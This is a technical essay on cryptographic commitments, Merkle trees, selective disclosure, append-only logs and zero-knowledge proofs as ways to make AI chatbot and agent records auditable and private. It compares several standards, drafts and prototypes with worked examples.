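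A larger curve would not delay a quantum attack for long. Babbush and colleagues expect that breaking a 1,024-bit curve would take almost 5,000 logical (error-corrected) qubits, compared with 1,200 to 1,450 for a 256-bit curve, but they warn that the larger curve may be broken soon after the smaller one.

This is a serious problem for a log that auditors may want to open in ten years. Archiving the old commitments under a newer hash function would not help, as it would with salted hashes, because the operator could still open the archived values to anything. Before the break, the operator would have to commit to the data again under a quantum-safe scheme and prove that the data is the same. Openings that an auditor had received and dated before the break would keep their value as evidence.

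### Replacements

The cryptocurrency Litecoin has an option to reverse this trade-off. Its private payments hide amounts with Pedersen commitments, but the design allows a switch to ElGamal commitments, which publish *g*^*r* next to *C*. The extra value fixes *r*, so only one *m* fits and binding becomes perfect. But a quantum computer could then work out *r* and read small values such as amounts. That may be the right choice for a currency, where a broken commitment means counterfeit money, but it is the wrong choice for an HIV diagnosis, which needs to stay private.

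In Litecoin, the sender and receiver agree on the random values for their Pedersen commitments through a key exchange based on elliptic curves. According to Babbush and colleagues, a quantum attacker could therefore recover those values and read the amounts. An operator that sends openings to auditors over the internet needs quantum-safe encryption for the same reason.

Babbush and colleagues name hash-based and lattice-based protocols as the long-term replacements for systems built on elliptic curves. They expect the hash-based ones to use more bandwidth and storage in Ethereum. Litecoin's developers rejected a post-quantum design because of its overhead. Some lattice-based commitments also allow addition, but they are much larger than a 33-byte Pedersen commitment.

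Adding commitments together is useless for prompts. For prompt records that must last, the hash-based construction by Halevi and Micali looks like the better choice, because Shor's algorithm doesn't break its binding. An ordinary salted hash is simpler still, if the operator is willing to rely on SHA-256 to keep the data secret.

### Use in AI systems

The log designs by Sharif, Kamimura and Reilly rely on hashes, as do MemMark and Mandato. None of them applies Pedersen commitments to interactions.

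Recent work on auditing models commits to the computation instead of the conversation. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider publishes a hash commitment to the model it claims to run. It also sends the user a commitment to the logits (the scores from which the model chose each token) with each answer. An auditor later demands proofs for randomly selected requests. Storing the logits takes about 1 KB per token even for the largest open-source models. *TensorCommitments* (2026) commits to blocks of a model's parameters and to its hidden states (the intermediate results of a run), so a customer can check the run with a few proofs without repeating it.

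By comparison, Pedersen commitments would add little overhead to a log. Seven commitments and their random values would add about 455 bytes to the example record, less than half of what *IMMACULATE* stores for one token, although the flag and range proofs would add more. By Pedersen's count, each commitment takes fewer than two multiplications per bit of *q*, or about 500 for a 256-bit group, a negligible amount of computation compared with generating four paragraphs of text. Designers more likely avoid the scheme because a salted hash is easier to implement correctly, and because an auditor who opens records one at a time doesn't need to add committed values.

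## Merkle trees and opening one field at a time

An operator could publish a separate salted hash for every field, but the example record alone would need seven. A Merkle tree reduces any number of fields to one published hash and still lets the operator open a single field with a short proof. The proof includes hashes of data that should stay closed, so it can expose a neighbouring field unless the operator salts every field.

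### A tree over four fields

Take the prompt, policy version, filter threshold and refusal flag from the example record. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe a widely copied way to build the tree, which they use for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The operator puts a zero byte (0x00) in front of each field and hashes it to get the leaves:

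- *L*₁ = H(0x00 || prompt)
- *L*₂ = H(0x00 || "2026-11-b")
- *L*₃ = H(0x00 || "0.80")
- *L*₄ = H(0x00 || "No")

It then hashes the leaves in pairs, this time with the byte 0x01 in front, and hashes the two results together to get the root:

- *N*₁₂ = H(0x01 || *L*₁ || *L*₂)
- *N*₃₄ = H(0x01 || *L*₃ || *L*₄)
- root = H(0x01 || *N*₁₂ || *N*₃₄)

```
                root
              /      \
          N12          N34
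         /   \        /   \
       L1     L2    L3     L4
   prompt  policy  threshold  refusal
```

The operator publishes only the root, which is 32 bytes long. To open the threshold, it gives the auditor the value "0.80", its position in the list and two hashes, *L*₄ and *N*₁₂. The auditor then works up the tree:

1. Hash "0.80" with its zero byte to get *L*₃.
2. Combine *L*₃ with *L*₄ to get *N*₃₄.
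3. Combine *N*₁₂ with *N*₃₄ to get a root.
4. Compare this root with the published one.

The two hashes are the inclusion proof. If the operator claims the threshold was 0.60, the auditor computes a different *L*₃ and then the wrong root. To avoid that, the operator would have to find a collision.

Doubling the number of leaves adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a tree with a million leaves needs at most 20 hashes, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, while a list of all million leaf hashes takes up 32 megabytes. The saving is negligible for one record with four fields, but it matters in a log of many records, where the root of each record can be a leaf in a larger tree.

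The number of leaves doesn't have to be a power of two. Laurie and colleagues put the largest power of two smaller than the total number of leaves on the left and the rest on the right. The example record's seven fields would split into four and three. The first six fields would each need a proof of three hashes, and the last, the time, would need two.

### Why leaves and inner nodes are hashed differently

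Without the bytes 0x00 and 0x01, *N*₁₂ would be the hash of the 64-byte string *L*₁ || *L*₂, and a field containing that string would have the same hash. The root would then fit two different records, the real one with four fields and a false one with two fields of 64 bytes each, so the commitment would no longer be binding. Such a string would look like gibberish as a filter threshold, but some fields in AI logs contain hashes, and it might look normal there.

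The extra bytes make the input for a leaf always start differently from the input for an inner node, so anyone who found a hash that worked as both would have found a collision. Laurie and colleagues say the tree needs this separation for second-preimage resistance, which means that nobody can find another input with the same hash as a given input.

### How a proof exposes the neighbouring field

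When the operator opens the threshold for an auditor entitled to see only that field, the auditor also receives *L*₄, the hash of the refusal flag. The auditor can then hash "Yes" and "No", each with a zero byte in front, and learn the flag by seeing which result matches *L*₄.

Changing the order of the fields would only expose a different one. If the policy version were next to the threshold, the auditor could identify it by trying the 50 or so versions from the past year.

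The other hash in the proof, *N*₁₂, is harder to use because a guesser has to get both the prompt and the policy version right. An auditor who doesn't know what the user asked learns nothing useful from it. But if the new employer obtained the proof and suspected the exact wording of the HIV question, it could test that wording with each of the 50 policy versions. People who see only the root have to guess all four fields together.

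Salting every leaf removes the problem. The operator puts a salted hash of each field into the tree instead of the bare value. The auditor still receives *L*₄, but would now have to guess a 128-bit salt as well as the flag. The inner nodes don't need salts, because they are hashes of values that nobody can guess. As with separate salted hashes, each field needs its own salt.

Reilly builds the tree this way in the draft for a public register of AI systems, with one salted commitment at each leaf and the fields sorted by name.

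### The Selective Disclosure Response

When an operator opens part of a record in Reilly's register, it sends the auditor a message called a Selective Disclosure Response. The message contains:

- the AI system's identifier and the record's number in the register
- the name, value and salt of each opened field
- the inclusion proof that connects each opened field to the record's root
- the identity of the recipient
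- the time of issue and, if the operator wants one, an expiry date
- the operator's signature over all of this.

The auditor must make four checks:

1. Recompute each commitment from the field's name, salt and value.
2. Follow the inclusion proof up to the record's root.
3. Confirm that this root matches the one in the registered record.
4. Confirm that the record is in the register.

An operator could have built a new tree around a threshold of 0.60 this morning and still pass the first two checks, because the hashes would match. Reilly warns that an auditor who stops there, without checking the register, has shown only that "someone signed a value".

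In Reilly's worked example, a customer asks where a company's support assistant processes its data. The company opens two fields, the regions and the subcontractors that receive the data, in a response that expires after 90 days. The customer learns nothing about the record's other eight hidden fields.

The signature covers the recipient's identity so that leaks can be traced. If the customer passes the response to a journalist, the customer's name goes with it, and removing the name would invalidate the signature. Reilly therefore advises operators to issue a separate response to each recipient, even when the contents are identical.

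This will probably catch careless leaks more often than deliberate ones. Someone who wanted to stay anonymous could throw away the signed message and pass on only the field's name, value and salt. Anyone can check those against the commitment in the public register, and they are the same for every recipient. Similarly, a contract can forbid people to use a response after its expiry date, but the salt in it will still work for checking the field.

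### SD-JWT and the mobile driving licence

Digital identity documents already use salted hashes to open one field at a time. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) specifies SD-JWT, a version of the JSON Web Token (JWT) that lets its holder show some fields and keep others closed. A JWT is a signed package of data that websites often use to confirm who a user is. The IETF published the SD-JWT specification in its RFC series of finished specifications in November 2025. Unlike the drafts by Reilly, Sharif and Kamimura, it has IETF approval.

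For each field, the issuer, such as a government office, writes a short text containing a salt, the field's name and its value. It hashes each text, lists the hashes in the token and signs the token. The holder receives the token and all the texts. To prove an address without revealing a date of birth, the holder sends only the token and the text for the address. The recipient hashes that text and looks for the resulting hash in the signed list.

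SD-JWT doesn't use a Merkle tree, because a list of hashes is short enough for a document with a dozen fields. Fett and colleagues recommend salts of at least 128 random bits, which is also Reilly's minimum, and require a new salt for every field.

SD-JWT also avoids a problem with Reilly's formula, in which an auditor who writes 0.8 instead of 0.80 gets the wrong hash. The recipient hashes the issuer's text exactly as it arrives instead of rebuilding it from the value, so it doesn't matter if the same value could be written in several ways.

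One of SD-JWT's security assumptions would be wrong for an AI log. Fett and colleagues recommend a collision-resistant hash function but call this "not essential" for the standard's expected uses. That makes sense for identity documents, where the recipient normally trusts the issuer and worries about the holder. In an AI log, the issuer is the operator, the party that might cheat. If the operator could find two texts with the same hash, it could commit to one and later open the other.

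The international standard for mobile driving licences, ISO's *Personal identification* (2021), also lets drivers choose which data to share. Fett and colleagues classify both it and SD-JWT as formats based on salted hashes.

### Decoy hashes

The number of hashes in a token can reveal information even if all the fields are closed. Fett and colleagues give the example of a membership number that an issuer includes only for members of a group. They recommend adding a decoy, the hash of a random number, to the tokens of people who aren't members. The issuer must also hide the original order of the fields, for instance by shuffling the hashes.

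An AI operator might want decoys for a field that exists in only some records, such as the result of a self-harm check. But an auditor can't distinguish decoys from real fields, so a dishonest operator could claim that an embarrassing field was a decoy. Reilly suggests giving every record the same set of fields, including those that don't apply to it. This works better for audits because each hash then belongs to a named field that the auditor can ask the operator to open.

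### Linking repeated presentations

If a person shows one SD-JWT to two websites, both receive the same signature and the same list of salted hashes. The websites can compare these and tell that they dealt with the same person, even if that person opened no fields. According to Fett and colleagues, every format based on salted hashes has this problem, including the mobile driving licence.

Fett and colleagues suggest that the issuer give each holder a batch of tokens with the same data but fresh salts and keys, and rounded or slightly randomised dates. If the holder uses each token only once, the websites have no hashes in common to compare. This doesn't protect the holder from the issuer, which may know who received each token. A website can send the token back to the issuer, and they point out that a government could order websites to do so.

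BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, avoid the problem because the holder never shows the signature itself. The issuer signs all the fields together. For each presentation, the holder does the following:

1. Disguise the signature with fresh random numbers.
2. Reveal the chosen fields.
3. Prove in zero knowledge that the disguised value comes from a valid signature on a list that includes those fields.

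As in the proof that a Pedersen commitment contains 0 or 1, the holder answers a challenge without revealing the secret numbers behind the answer. Because the holder picks new random numbers every time, two presentations share no signature or hash, and even the issuer can't connect them. The opened fields can still identify the holder, for instance if one is an account number. BBS relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge new signatures, although it couldn't link old presentations.

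Linkability is a bigger risk when users present AI records than when operators do. If an operator opens the same record for a regulator and a court, both should be able to see that it is the same record, and matching hashes make this easy. But suppose the operator gave users a signed record with each answer, and the employee showed the policy version to a consumer group and the output to a doctor. If the consumer group and the doctor compared hashes, they would learn that both fields came from one conversation.

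BBS signatures would prevent this only if the employee didn't also have to point to the record's entry in a public log, because that entry would link the two presentations again.

### What selective disclosure leaves open

Field names can reveal information even when the values are hidden. Reilly's register publishes the names of all hidden fields, so a field called "crisis referral" would be revealing if it appeared in only some records. SD-JWT hides the names of hidden fields too, but the issuer's identity can be just as informative. Fett and colleagues imagine a cancer research institute that issues only cancer registry documents, so anyone holding one is presumably a patient. A record from a chatbot for people with HIV would have the same problem.

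An auditor can also combine fields opened at different times. The auditor might ask in March for the filter thresholds of some records, in June for their timestamps and in September for their user identifiers. None of these requests seems especially intrusive, but together they reveal when each of those people used the chatbot.

Reilly recommends narrow responses and expiry dates to limit this, and observes that asking for one more field takes an auditor almost no effort. The draft also lets operators enter requests in the register, so others can see whether an auditor habitually asks for too much. Fett and colleagues advise recipients of identity documents to keep only the result of a check and whatever data they need. Auditors often can't follow this advice, because they may have to produce their evidence later, and the standard makes an exception for legal audit requirements.

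A genuine field can also mislead when it is opened alone. The refusal flag in the example record is "No", but a polite reply that never answered the question might get the same flag. An operator accused of encouraging self-harm could open only a hundred answers in which its chatbot told the user to seek help, and all of them would pass every cryptographic check.

The best defence is for the auditor, not the operator, to choose what to open. The auditor has to know which fields and records exist to do this, which is a good reason to publish field names despite what they can reveal.

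### Chat transcripts with branches and deletions

Real conversations are harder to commit to than a fixed set of fields, because users edit their questions, ask for new answers and delete whole chats. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a system for transcripts that change in these ways. It is meant to let people prove what a chatbot told them, since screenshots are easy to forge and a sharing link often shows whatever the server currently stores.

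VCT (Verifiable Conversation Transcript) hashes each question together with its answer. The hash also covers the model settings, details of any uploaded files, the time and the hash of the previous pair, so the pairs form a chain. If the user regenerates an answer or edits an earlier question, the chain splits into two branches and the system keeps both.

Merkle trees then combine the chains. The last hash of each branch is a leaf in the conversation's tree, and the root of each conversation's tree is a leaf in the tree for the user's account. After every change, the user's device and the server both sign the root of the account's tree, so neither can later deny having agreed to it.

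When a user deletes a conversation, the server replaces its root with a hash of the old root, a deletion label and the time. The server can then remove the text, but the account still contains evidence that a conversation existed.

Sharing part of a conversation takes three steps:

1. The user picks some pairs, and the user's device checks an inclusion proof for each against the signed account root.
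2. The server links the chosen pairs into a new chain that doesn't depend on the rest of the conversation, and both sides sign its last hash.
3. The recipient recomputes the new chain and checks the two signatures.

The recipient never sees the inclusion proofs, and so receives no hashes of the pairs that stay private. This avoids exposing neighbouring data without salting every leaf, but the recipient has to rely on the two signatures. If the user and the operator agreed to invent a conversation, the recipient couldn't tell.

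Users can share only whole pairs, so they can't show an answer while hiding the question, or open the model settings alone. Two pairs from distant parts of a conversation will be next to each other in the shared chain. Their timestamps show the gap between them but not what anyone said during it. Xing and colleagues list misleading selection by users as a threat, but the signatures prove only that nobody altered the selected pairs.

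The published formula also joins the question directly to the answer before hashing. Unless the software marks the boundary, someone could move a sentence from the end of the question to the start of the answer without changing the hash.

Xing and colleagues tested a prototype written in Python on a single computer, repeating each measurement 50 times. The average times leave out the language model, the network and disk storage:

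| Operation | At most one conversation, short test messages | 100 conversations, short test messages | 20 conversations, about 21 KB per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a pair, branch or conversation, or deleting a conversation | 0.26–0.31 ms | 6.8–7.4 ms | 8.5–9.1 ms |
| Merging changes from several devices | 0.26–0.31 ms | 18.5 ms | 58.3 ms |
| Preparing an extract to share | 0.07 ms | 0.15 ms | 1.53 ms |
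| Checking a shared extract | 0.17 ms | 0.23–0.24 ms | 1.52 ms |

Even the slowest of these would be hard to notice next to the time a chatbot takes to write an answer. The hashes and signatures also take up little space. For 20 conversations with 100 pairs of realistic length, they came to 20,896 bytes, or 0.9% of the size of the text. They took up about three times as much space as the text in the test messages, but only because those messages were so short.

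The reported proof sizes are less representative. In the account with 100 conversations, the sampled proof took 256 bytes (four hashes written as 64 characters each). But the test used the last conversation in the tree, and the last leaf of an uneven tree can have an unusually short proof. Of the 100 conversations, 96 would need seven hashes, or 448 bytes, which is still very little data.

The prototype takes a more important shortcut by leaving out the bytes that distinguish leaves from inner nodes. Xing and colleagues mention only that this may make the prototype incompatible with other software, but a version for real use should include those bytes for security too.

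## Missing records and what a log's structure reveals

A Merkle root fixes every record under it, but an operator could delete an embarrassing conversation before computing the root. It could also write a record today and date it last week, or show a regulator one root and a court another. To detect such tampering, outsiders need counts, times and copies of old roots, which also reveal when and how much people used the system.

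### Hash chains

The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || record *i*).

If the operator changes or removes the 500th of 1,000 records, the later hashes no longer match. But if it removes the last ten, the other 990 still form a valid chain. An operator that holds the only copy can also remove any record and recompute all the hashes after it.

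Records can also go missing by accident. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether AI agents may use a tool and logs each decision in a hash chain. In five runs, Shaw set the database to confirm entries before they were safely on disk, then crashed it. The crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain still passed verification.

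The service normally saves each decision before answering, and does not answer if the save fails. With that setting, Shaw found that no returned decision was missing from the log in 70 runs, which covered 155,946 requests and 13 kinds of fault. Saving took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and on a laptop one customer's chain could handle about 58 decisions a second. The log also held 287 decisions that never reached the client, so an auditor can't assume that every action in the log took place.

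Detecting a shortened chain requires a witness, which Zorz (2026) describes in *Halo-record* as an outside party that regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the witness has stored a count of 1,000 and the operator later produces 990 records, the mismatch shows that records are missing. A witness run by the operator would not convince anyone else.

### Proving that a log only grew

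In a hash chain, an auditor has to process every record between one stored hash and the next. An append-only Merkle log replaces this work with a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that a newer version of the log contains every record in the older one, in the same order.

Laurie and colleagues give an example in which the log grows from three records to seven. The letters *a* to *f* and *j* are the hashes of the seven records:

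```
            new root
           /        \
          k          l
        /   \      /   \
       g     h    i     j
      / \   / \  / \
     a   b c   d e  f
```

The old root was the hash of *g* and *c*. The log sends the auditor *c*, *d*, *g* and *l*, and the auditor does the following:

1. Combine *g* and *c*, and compare the result with the old root.
2. Combine *c* and *d* to get *h*.
3. Combine *g* and *h* to get *k*.
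4. Combine *k* and *l*, and compare the result with the new root.

If the operator had altered or removed any of the first three records, it would need a hash collision to pass both comparisons. A consistency proof for a log with a million records needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. Since *c* and *d* are hashes of individual records, those records need salts, just as neighbouring fields do in an inclusion proof.

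A consistency proof can't show an auditor that a court has received a different root, because each could hold a log that grew correctly from its own earlier version. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party unless they can compare the signed roots they receive, a practice known as gossip. Their specification leaves the method of comparison open. Two conflicting signed roots for the same number of records would prove misconduct to anyone.

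### Backdated records

The operator chooses what time to write in a record, so after a complaint on 9 December, it could add a record dated 1 December with a filter threshold of 0.60.

An outside timestamp would expose a backdated record. A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the current time, which proves that the hashed data existed by then. If the operator gets the log's root timestamped every evening, a genuine record from 1 December should be under that evening's root. A hash chain also gives an earliest time for each record's hash, because nobody could have computed it before the previous record's hash existed.

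Reilly requires a timestamp on the register's latest hash at least once a day, and a copy in an independent archive that outsiders can use without the operator's permission. A checker who can't confirm the timestamp must not report the record as verified. Even a thief with the operator's signing key couldn't insert a record before the last timestamped hash, but anyone who controls the register can still rewrite what came after it.

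### Receipts from a transparency service

The IETF published the SCITT architecture in June 2026. Unlike the individual drafts, this document, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), represents IETF consensus. It is about software supply chains, but the transparency service that runs the log doesn't need to understand the entries, so it could hold AI records too. Registration works like this:

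1. The operator signs a statement, which can contain just a hash if the record is too sensitive to send.
2. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and notes the time.
4. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.

Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The log must be append-only, and everyone with access must see the same sequence of statements. The service also has to register its policies in the log, so it can't change them unnoticed.

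A dishonest service could still break these rules. Kamimura suggests registering with several services, comparing their signed roots and anchoring them in public ledgers. He acknowledges, however, that the refusal-events draft offers no protection if the operator and the service collude.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that a registered statement may be false, that the log's order may differ from the order in which issuers signed, and that issuers can register only some of their statements. To counter selective registration, they say people should reject statements without receipts. This can work for website certificates, because a browser can refuse one that no log has promised to include. But chatbot users accept answers without receipts, so an AI operator loses nothing by leaving an answer out of the log.

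*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for registering whole agent conversations with such services, including messages, tool calls and reasoning. It is an individual draft without IETF endorsement, and its first version expired in August 2026.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Two companies in a dispute may never have agreed on a transparency service, so *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a public blockchain instead. For each action an agent takes, the software records what the agent proposed, which policy checks ran, whether a person approved, what was executed and what changed. It also records the sources the agent used, the version of the agent's code and who delegated the task.

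The recorder chains these events together and builds a Merkle tree for each batch, in most of the tests 100 events. It then hashes the batch's Merkle root *M*ₜ together with the previous published value:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ || *R*ₜ₋₁).

It publishes *R*ₜ, which is 32 bytes long, with a pointer to the previous value. Because of this link, a missing batch is noticeable.

The operator keeps the details of each event encrypted under a separate key, so it can disclose one event without the rest. For each event, the log contains a readable tool name and time, and a hash of the details. The paper mentions no salt for this hash, so someone with the log could test guesses, but each guess would have to cover all of an event's details.

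Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead and tried each kind of tampering at ten places in a simulated log:

| Log | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Conflicting versions detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Structured log with hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
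| Merkle batches added | 48.8 µs | 512 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Blockchain added | 47.6 µs | 512 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed changes to the final event because there is no later hash to check it against. The full system took about 27 microseconds longer per event than the plain log. On 38 events from real coding agents, the difference was about 14 microseconds. Closing a batch took around 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare the blockchain transaction, which a real system could do in the background. The projected fees for 100,000 events were $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These fee projections combine measurements from a test network with assumed prices.

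An operator that keeps the only copy of a log can rewrite it and recompute every hash. With Agent Flight Recorder, the rewritten log would no longer match the published values. But the operator still runs the recorder and can delay publication, and if it loses the stored details, the blockchain can't restore them. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't promise completeness. If an event never reaches the recorder, or someone removes it before its batch closes, a reader can't tell from the log alone.

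### One outcome for every attempt

Kamimura's draft has a completeness rule for finding some of these omissions. For each request that the operator logs as an attempt, it must later log exactly one outcome: refused, generated or error. The totals must then satisfy

attempts = refused + generated + errors.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests:

| Log | Attempts | Refused | Generated | Errors | Sum of outcomes |
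|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,000 | 20 | 975 | 5 | 1,000 |
| One outcome missing | 1,000 | 20 | 974 | 5 | 999 |
| An attempt and its outcome missing | 999 | 20 | 974 | 5 | 999 |

The second log fails the check. Auditors also have to match each outcome to its attempt, because one attempt with no outcome and another with two would give the right totals. A mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as a request still waiting for human review, so Kamimura recommends that operators document how long outcomes can take. The transparency service doesn't check the rule, so auditors have to.

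The third log passes even though a request has disappeared from it. To notice this, an auditor needs a commitment to everything the operator registered, such as the transparency service's own log or a timestamped batch with a fixed number of events. Even that would not help if the operator never logged the request.

Kamimura acknowledges both limits. In version -04, he replaces an earlier claim that logging attempts first "prevents" selective logging with the claim that it makes selective logging detectable among registered attempts.

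The second limit matters a lot for the case that motivated the draft. Kamimura writes that in January 2026, Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that its moderation systems were working. The format could have helped outsiders confirm the refusals that the provider logged, but it couldn't have revealed images that the provider left out of the log.

### Records kept by someone else

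Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better protection of the operator's own records can't close this gap. For example, a chatbot may have handled 1,000 requests in December and followed its policy every time. Or it may have handled those 1,000 the same way but broken the policy on one more request, which the operator didn't log. The operator's records would be identical in both cases, including the hashes, signatures and timestamps, so an auditor who relies on them alone can't conclude that the chatbot always followed its policy.

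Proving that a violation occurred is easier than proving that none did, because one authenticated example can be enough. To support a claim of no violations, the auditor needs a record from someone who would have seen any violation. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The auditor still can't be sure that the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account.

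Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on software that logs its own agent's actions. A hash chain over that log flagged none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders at five points, including every model call and tool call. Each recorder keeps its signing keys in protected hardware and numbers the events on each channel, so an omitted event leaves a gap in the numbering. The recorders do not capture actions that bypass these points.

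Chatbot users could also keep records. If each answer came with a receipt, a user could show that the log should contain that answer. But users could expose omissions only in their own conversations, and only if they kept the receipts.

### A signed claim of completeness

Reilly's register has the same problem when nobody registers an AI system. The draft addresses this with a completeness attestation, a signed statement that the operator should publish at least every three months. It gives the parts of the organisation the operator claims the register covers, the method for finding AI systems there, any known gaps and the number of active systems.

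The attestation gives auditors a specific claim to test, although it doesn't detect omissions itself. If a company states that the register covers all its European offices and an auditor finds an unregistered system in Paris, the statement is wrong. The search method can be just asking staff to declare their systems, which Reilly considers weak evidence. The draft advises auditors to compare the register with network traffic, the applications employees sign in to, and spending on AI suppliers.

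Reilly expects the most likely failure to be human misunderstanding, in which "a verified register is read as a governed deployment". Verification shows that an operator made a statement at a certain time and hasn't silently changed it. It doesn't show that the statement was accurate or that anyone supervised the system properly. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice could have a log in which every attempt has exactly one outcome. Reilly therefore advises against software that labels verified results "compliant", "approved" or "safe".

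### What times and counts reveal

The details that help auditors find missing records are also informative to everyone else who can see them:

| Detail | Gap an auditor might notice | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time | An hour without records on a busy day | When people used the service |
| Session identifier | A conversation that starts in the middle | Which requests belong together |
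| Record count | Fewer records than a witness counted | How busy the service is |
| Policy name | No records under a policy that should have applied | What kind of request it probably was |

Suppose the operator has salted every prompt and output, but the log shows a session of nine requests that began at 14:03 under a policy called "sexual-health-2". If the new employer knows that the employee was using the chatbot then, it learns the subject and length of the conversation without opening any prompt or output. Removing the time field might not help, because Kamimura recommends event identifiers in the UUIDv7 format, which contain the creation time.

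Logs can also expose information about operators. Reilly points out that a burst of suspension records would reveal an incident before anyone published a report on it. Laurie and colleagues note that public certificate logs can reveal website names that would otherwise be hard to discover. In the SCITT architecture, Birkholz and colleagues warn that comparing a log with related databases could reveal the order in which items were built, signed and uploaded.

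### Batching, padding and access limits

Reilly recommends adding entries in batches on a fixed schedule, which hides the time of each entry if the entries don't show it. The auditor then knows only that a record existed by the end of its batch, and the operator has until then to alter or remove it. Kamimura suggests registering events daily for voluntary use, within minutes where record-keeping rules apply, and within seconds for the highest assurance.

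Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated this period for Agent Flight Recorder, assuming one event per second. A batch of ten leaves a window of ten seconds and costs about $23 per 100,000 events on the cheaper network, while a batch of 1,000 leaves about 17 minutes and costs 23 cents. Larger batches cost less and hide event times better, but auditors need small ones.

A fixed publication schedule is important because the timing of entries can reveal activity. Agent Flight Recorder closes a batch after a set number of events, so the times of its public entries show how busy the agent is. Reilly's draft undermines its own advice by requiring the operator to publish a new hash immediately after an incident or suspension. This lets auditors establish when the event happened, but everyone else can also see from the unscheduled hash that something happened. Batching gives users of a very small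 service little privacy, because if only one person used it that day, the whole batch is about that person.

Padding every record to the same set of fields makes the log bigger, and an auditor can't tell that a field is empty unless the operator opens it. Reilly pads only the fields within each record, so the number of records stays visible. Dummy records could hide that number, but an auditor would then need the operator's help to count the real requests.

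Kamimura recommends limiting access, which hides all these details from the general public but also stops outsiders from counting records, looking for gaps or finding their own conversations. When fewer readers can compare what they received, a dishonest operator can more easily show them different versions of the log. A service could publish its roots and keep the entries private, but anyone checking a consistency proof needs to know how many records each root covers, so the public would still learn how much people use the system.

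## Proving facts about a record without opening it

A regulator may want to know whether the answer in the example record came from the model the operator had committed to or from a cheaper one. Opening the record wouldn't settle this, because the text of an answer doesn't show which model produced it. The regulator could check by rerunning the prompt, but that would require the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which the operator wants to keep secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can convince the regulator that the answer came from the committed model without revealing the prompt or the weights.

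### One statement about the example record

Suppose the operator has published three commitments: *c*ₘ to the weights, *c*ₚ to the prompt (including the system prompt) and *c*ₒ to the output. It wants to prove that it can open them to some weights, some prompt and some output, and that the model with those weights gives that output for that prompt.

| Public | Secret |
|---|---|
| The three commitments | The weights, the prompt and the output |
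| The model's program, without its weights | The random values that open the commitments |
| The proof | Every intermediate result of the run |

The checker feeds the public column into a verification program, which accepts or rejects the proof. An honest operator's proof must always pass (completeness). An operator with feasible computing power must have only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted (soundness). The proof must reveal nothing except that the statement is true (zero-knowledge).

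The proof that a Pedersen commitment contains 0 or 1 is zero-knowledge. Anyone who knew the auditor's challenge in advance could fake the exchange without knowing the secret, so a transcript of the exchange can't reveal the secret.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't make a weak commitment secure. If *c*ₚ were a plain hash of the prompt, the new employer could still test the HIV question against it. The statement being proved also has to fix the random numbers that chatbots use to pick tokens. Otherwise the operator could rerun the prompt until the committed model gave an answer the operator preferred, then prove that the model produced it.

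### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A checker can test a claimed product much faster than it can compute one. Suppose the operator claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where

- *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The checker picks a random pair of numbers, say *x* = (1, 3). It multiplies *B* by *x* to get (23, 31), then *A* by that result to get (85, 193). Multiplying *C* by *x* also gives (85, 193), so the claim passes. If the operator had written 51 instead of 50 in *C*, multiplying *C* by *x* would have given (85, 196), and the claim would have failed.

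A false *C* can pass for some choices of *x*, for instance if the second number in *x* is 0, so real systems draw the numbers in *x* from a range so large that this practically never happens. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the usual method.

The operator must commit to *C* before it learns *x*, or it could choose a false *C* that passes the check. If no checker is there to pick *x*, the operator can calculate *x* by hashing its commitments, so any change to *C* also changes *x*.

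The checker in this example sees all three matrices. To keep them hidden, the operator in one family of proof systems masks its intermediate results with random numbers and encodes them so that a single error spreads to many positions. The operator then commits to the encoded data with a Merkle tree and opens only a few randomly chosen positions, which are enough to expose an error but reveal nothing about the original numbers.

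### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype of this kind that its researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to check that a routing service or an attacker hasn't substituted another model. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports that FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic says makes it secure against quantum computers. Pedersen commitments don't have that protection.

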